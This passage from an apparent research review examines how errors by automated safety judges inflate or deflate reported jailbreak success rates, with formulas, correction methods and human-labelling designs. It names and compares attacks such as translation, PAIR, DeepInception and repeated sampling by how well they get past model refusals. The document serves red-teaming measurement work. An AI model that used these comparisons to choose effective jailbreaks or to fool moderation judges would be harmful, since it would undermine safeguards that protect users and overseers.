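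Feng and colleagues switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the moderation models' components, chosen for their role in the reaction to refusals. This cut the average flip rate by 79% and left overall accuracy (F1) on ordinary responses almost unchanged. But the models also became more likely to flag responses in general. Their average recall rose from 72% to 77%, and the published figures imply that precision fell from about 80% to 74%. Part of the drop in flip rate may therefore come from the models being stricter overall.

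Changing the training data could prevent the problem earlier. The low flip rates of the two Nemotron models suggest that more varied safe responses help. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim propose training safety judges on criteria that vary from case to case. Adversarial training would go further by including responses edited to fool the judge. It has had mixed results for image metrics, where stronger attacks removed most of the benefit for R-LPIPS. Both Zhou and colleagues and Feng and colleagues tested their remedies only with fixed additions, so their results don't show how the repaired judges would handle an attack designed to bypass the repair.

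## How judge errors change reported success rates

How much a judge's mistakes change a reported success rate depends on how often the attack really works, how many tries it gets, and whether the judge makes the same mistakes on every attack and chatbot.

### From error rates to a reported rate

Let t be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that people would call harmful. A judge flags a share R of the harmful responses, which is its recall. It also wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate. The reported success rate r is then

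r = Rt + f(1 − t).

The term Rt covers the real successes that the judge finds, and f(1 − t) covers the false successes.

Gao published the precision and recall of four judges on the same 596 responses from HarmBench. Those figures imply that people called 270 of the responses (45.3%) harmful. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the same figures and do not appear in Gao's paper.

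| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16.0% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| People | – | – | – | 45.3% |

The same responses would therefore give a success rate of 53%, 36%, 8% or 3%, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four judges, but it misses so many harmful responses that the success rate it gives is less than a fifth of the true rate.

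The direction of the error can also change with the true rate t. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overstates the rate when t is below f/(f + 1 − R) and understates it when t is above. For the HarmBench classifier, this threshold is 86%, so it overstates the success rates of nearly all attacks. For Phi-3.5-mini, the threshold is 26%, so it overstates the success rates of weak attacks and understates those of strong ones.

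### Two ways to correct the rate

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. Since precision is the share of flags that are right, the product is Rt. This removes the false successes but, as Gao notes, can't make up for low recall. The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few successes, and lowers its rate from 52.9% to 44.1%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate only falls from 8.4% to 7.9%.

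The other correction solves the formula for t:

t = (r − f) / (R − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. The estimator requires R to be larger than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the two were equal, the judge would flag harmful and harmless responses equally often, so the rate at which it flags responses would not depend on t.

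The two corrections diverge when someone takes a judge's published figures and applies them to a new attack. Suppose the HarmBench classifier keeps its recall of 0.974 and its false-positive rate of 0.16, but the new attack really works only 5% of the time. The reported rate is

0.974 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.95 = 0.20.

Multiplying 20% by the old precision of 0.835 gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. Inverting the formula gives (0.20 − 0.16)/(0.974 − 0.16), or 5%.

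The old precision no longer holds because it came from a set in which almost half of the responses were harmful. When only 5% are harmful, there are far more harmless responses to flag by mistake, and the classifier's precision drops to about 24%. It is therefore a mistake to borrow a precision figure from another paper. Gao advises measuring precision on a labelled part of the same data, which avoids this problem, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* did so when it corrected its success rates.

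Inversion has a price, which is a wide margin of error. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − f)²,

where n is the number of responses in the new test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled to measure f and R. With Gao's 326 harmless and 270 harmful responses and a new test of 1,000, the estimate of 5% has a 95% interval from 0% to about 10.5%. Most of that uncertainty comes from f, even though 326 labels went into measuring it.

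### When the error rates themselves change

Inversion also assumes that R and f are the same in the new test as in the labelled set. If the real false-positive rate is f + e, the inverted estimate is wrong by

e(1 − t)/(R − f).

In the example with a true success rate of 5%, suppose the new attack produces stranger responses and the judge's false-positive rate rises from 16% to 22%. Correcting the reported rate with the old false-positive rate then gives an estimate of 12%. If the false-positive rate instead falls to 10%, the same correction gives −2%.

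A negative corrected rate at least shows that something has gone wrong. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports figures that produce one. When its developers compared the judge with human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. A judge with those error rates should flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all are safe. But the benchmark reports unsafe rates of only 11.08% for ordinary requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. Correcting these rates for the judge's errors gives about −59% and −42%.

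The judge must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, at most about 11% for ordinary requests. The labelled set covered 15 requests and 12 chatbots, while the benchmark used 264 requests and 8 chatbots, so the responses may have differed considerably. The developers warn that the absolute rates aren't precise but consider the judge stable enough to compare chatbots with one another.

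If R and f are the same for two chatbots, subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels f and leaves the true difference multiplied by R − f. The gap shrinks but keeps its direction. The benchmark instead grades each chatbot by dividing its rate by that of a reference system, which doesn't cancel f. Suppose the true rates are 4% for a chatbot and 1% for the reference, with R = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The reported rates are then 13.2% and 10.8%, so a chatbot that is four times as bad as the reference appears only 1.2 times as bad, and its grade changes from "Poor" to "Good".

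If a judge's error rates differ between two models, it can rank the less accurate model higher. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge whether two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates when Mistral Large was the judge.

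| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inversion, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a worse result than no correction, and the interval excluded the true value. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (R − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen), and dividing by such a small number magnifies every mismatch. PPI++ starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the average. Its estimate had the right direction, but its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting R − f for each model and weakening the claim when the value is low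 or differs between models.

### What repeated attempts do to the error rate

When an attack gets several tries per request, the relevant false-positive rate is the rate per request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses to a request.

If the attack breaks 20% of requests and the judge catches all of those, the reported rate is 0.20 + 0.634 × 0.80, or about 71%. To keep false successes to 5% of the unbroken requests, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless response in 2,000. With the 10,000 tries of Best-of-N, the limit would be one in 195,000. Verifying even the one-in-2,000 rate with 95% confidence would take almost 6,000 harmless responses without a single error.

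The assumption that the judge's errors are independent makes a large difference. Suppose its 1% error rate comes entirely from one request in 100, where it misreads every harmless response. More attempts then add no false successes, and the rate stays at 1%. Real judges probably fall between this case and full independence, so a tester has to measure the error rate for requests rather than calculate it from the error rate for responses.

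*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) took this approach with a different kind of evaluation. Its judges make several decisions that combine into one label, and that label could be wrong even if most of the decisions are right, so the researchers had people check the final labels.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes having the judge assess each jailbreak several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes many errors caused by randomness in the judge. If a harmless response has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged on each call, it has a 0.1% chance of being flagged three times in a row. The paper also treats any response flagged on every call as harmful. This doesn't follow, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

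### Comparing attacks and chatbots

Suppose attacks A and B both really succeed 30% of the time, and the judge's recall is 90% for both. It wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless responses but 20% of B's, perhaps because B leaves the chatbot producing confused text. The reported rates are

A: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%

B: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 41.0%.

B appears to be much stronger, and would still come out ahead if A's true rate were 35%.

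Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable chatbots look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of the attacks on each chatbot truly succeed and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge has a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first chatbot, and 90% and 30% on the second. It therefore misses more successful attacks than it falsely reports on the first chatbot, and does the reverse on the second.

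They also collect cases where this seems to have happened. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that two different judges often mistook its particular way of responding safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Another team's judge flagged responses that contained only special markers, such as the one that ends a text, until the team filtered them out.

Judge errors are only part of Chouldechova and colleagues' argument. A success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and they set two conditions for comparing two rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its probability accurately (measurement validity). They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took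 part.

Their main example is a 2023 attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how a chatbot picks its words. Its developers reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG drew only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

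Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2 on 100 requests, with 49 responses to each request at each setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at around 20% for most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 (the best-of-49 rate) rose as the settings became more random. The best-of-49 rate also depends on how the successes are spread across requests. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, both rates are 20%. If all 100 requests succeed 20% of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. More random settings moved many requests from practically no chance of success to a small one.

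A fair baseline for an attack with 50 tries is therefore the plain request sent 50 times. On one set of 160 requests, this baseline had a success rate of 83% against Llama 2 7B. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks and less than 60% for most of them. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the sophisticated attacks did much better than repetition.

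The choice of requests can also make a success rate a poor measure of safety, even if the judge is perfectly accurate about whether the chatbot complied. One set of requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They ran eight attacks against three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results separately with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B using StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives the average success rates of five of the attacks, in per cent.

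| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Prompt refined by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Nested science-fiction story (DeepInception) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion techniques (PAP) | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

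Translation was the strongest of the eight attacks by two of the measures and the weakest by the third. The low figure is more believable, because in 31 of 50 final responses that the researchers read from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. The classifier gave translation a far higher score than Qwen3 did and DeepInception a far lower one, so it isn't just a stricter judge.

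Some of the disagreement comes from how responses were selected for judging. When an attack produced several responses, the phrase search and Qwen3 counted a success if any passed, while the classifier judged only one, chosen by a separate model. Nobody has checked Qwen3's verdicts in this setting against independent human labels, and two of the attacks also used Qwen3 to write or select prompts.

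Another ranking reversed when both methods had the same limit on attempts. On the model Vicuna, rewording succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, as judged by Qwen3, but rewording could use up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both could use at most five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%. This second comparison also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not account for the whole reversal.

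Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times. With one try, none had succeeded by any measure. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by the phrase search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One of the researchers read the responses and put the rate at about 42%, without using a formal standard. Repetition therefore seems to have made many requests really succeed, but the two weaker judges, the phrase search and the classifier, reported roughly double the researcher's figure.

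### Checking a success rate against human labels

The safest way to correct a success rate is to have people label some of the responses it was calculated from, so the correction doesn't depend on error rates from another test. They should label random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labelling only flagged responses, as in the human audit of harm judges and the review of watermark removal, measures false successes but can't reveal missed ones.

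Let a be the share of flagged responses that people call harmful, and b the share of unflagged responses that they call harmful. The corrected rate is

t = ra + (1 − r)b.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the general form of this design. The judge scores everything, people label a random part of it, and the estimate combines the two. Because the researcher sets each item's chance of getting a human label, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts people's answers badly, although the interval is then wider.

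The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[r² a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − r)² b(1 − b)/n₀],

with n₁ labels for flagged responses and n₀ for unflagged ones. Suppose a judge flags 20% of several thousand responses, and a small pilot suggests that people would accept 60% of the flagged responses and 5% of the others. The corrected rate would be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%. For a margin of 3 percentage points, the fewest labels that suffice are 114 for flagged responses and 203 for unflagged ones, 317 in all. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 574 labels.

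The unflagged responses need more labels in total because there are four times as many of them, and even a small share of missed successes adds up. But the flagged responses, which are 20% of the total, get 36% of the labels because the judge's verdict is less informative for them. Kim also advises collecting more labels where the judge predicts human judgments poorly.

Using the labels to estimate R and f for an inversion often gives a less precise estimate of the success rate than ignoring the judge and having people label the same number of test responses. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods. They found that if the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of response, it must be right at least 85% of the time for inversion to give a tighter estimate, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they examined on one set of human preferences was accurate enough.

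Some evaluations already sample both verdicts. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, checked equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures. In the final evaluation, the judge agreed with people on 98% of the sample, and every error was a false success. Judged successes made up half of the sample, which implies a precision of about 96%. Overall agreement on a sample split equally between verdicts doesn't apply to the evaluation as a whole, so a and b have to go into the formula separately.

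The researchers also warn that finding no missed successes doesn't mean there were none. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of m contains zero cases, the true share could be as high as 3/m. If people found no missed successes among the 203 unflagged responses in the example, the share could be as high as 1.5%, which would add 1.2 points to the success rate. The formula for the margin of error would count this uncertainty as zero, so the report should give the upper limit instead.

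Human labels should cover each attack and chatbot that a paper compares. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots help with research misconduct, had three people label 200 responses for each of five ways of framing the request. Its two judges agreed with the majority human label on about 91% of responses overall, but agreement was lowest for covert requests. The people also agreed with one another least on those requests, so judge errors may not fully explain the lower agreement.

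When an attack gets several tries, the sample should consist of whole requests. For a flagged request, people can read the flagged responses until they find a real success. For an unflagged request, reading a random selection of its responses is only a partial check, and the paper should report how many were read.

Responses to the same request also tend to resemble each other, so 300 labels from 30 requests contain less information than 300 from separate requests. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole requests at random, with replacement, recalculating the corrected rate each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method with scientific papers instead of requests, redrawing 82 papers 10,000 times.

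A paper should give the raw rate, the number of tries per request, and the corrected rate with its interval. If it compares two attacks, it should also give an interval for the difference between their rates. When the attacks are tested on separate samples and each rate has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, so a lead of 4 points would not establish which attack was stronger.
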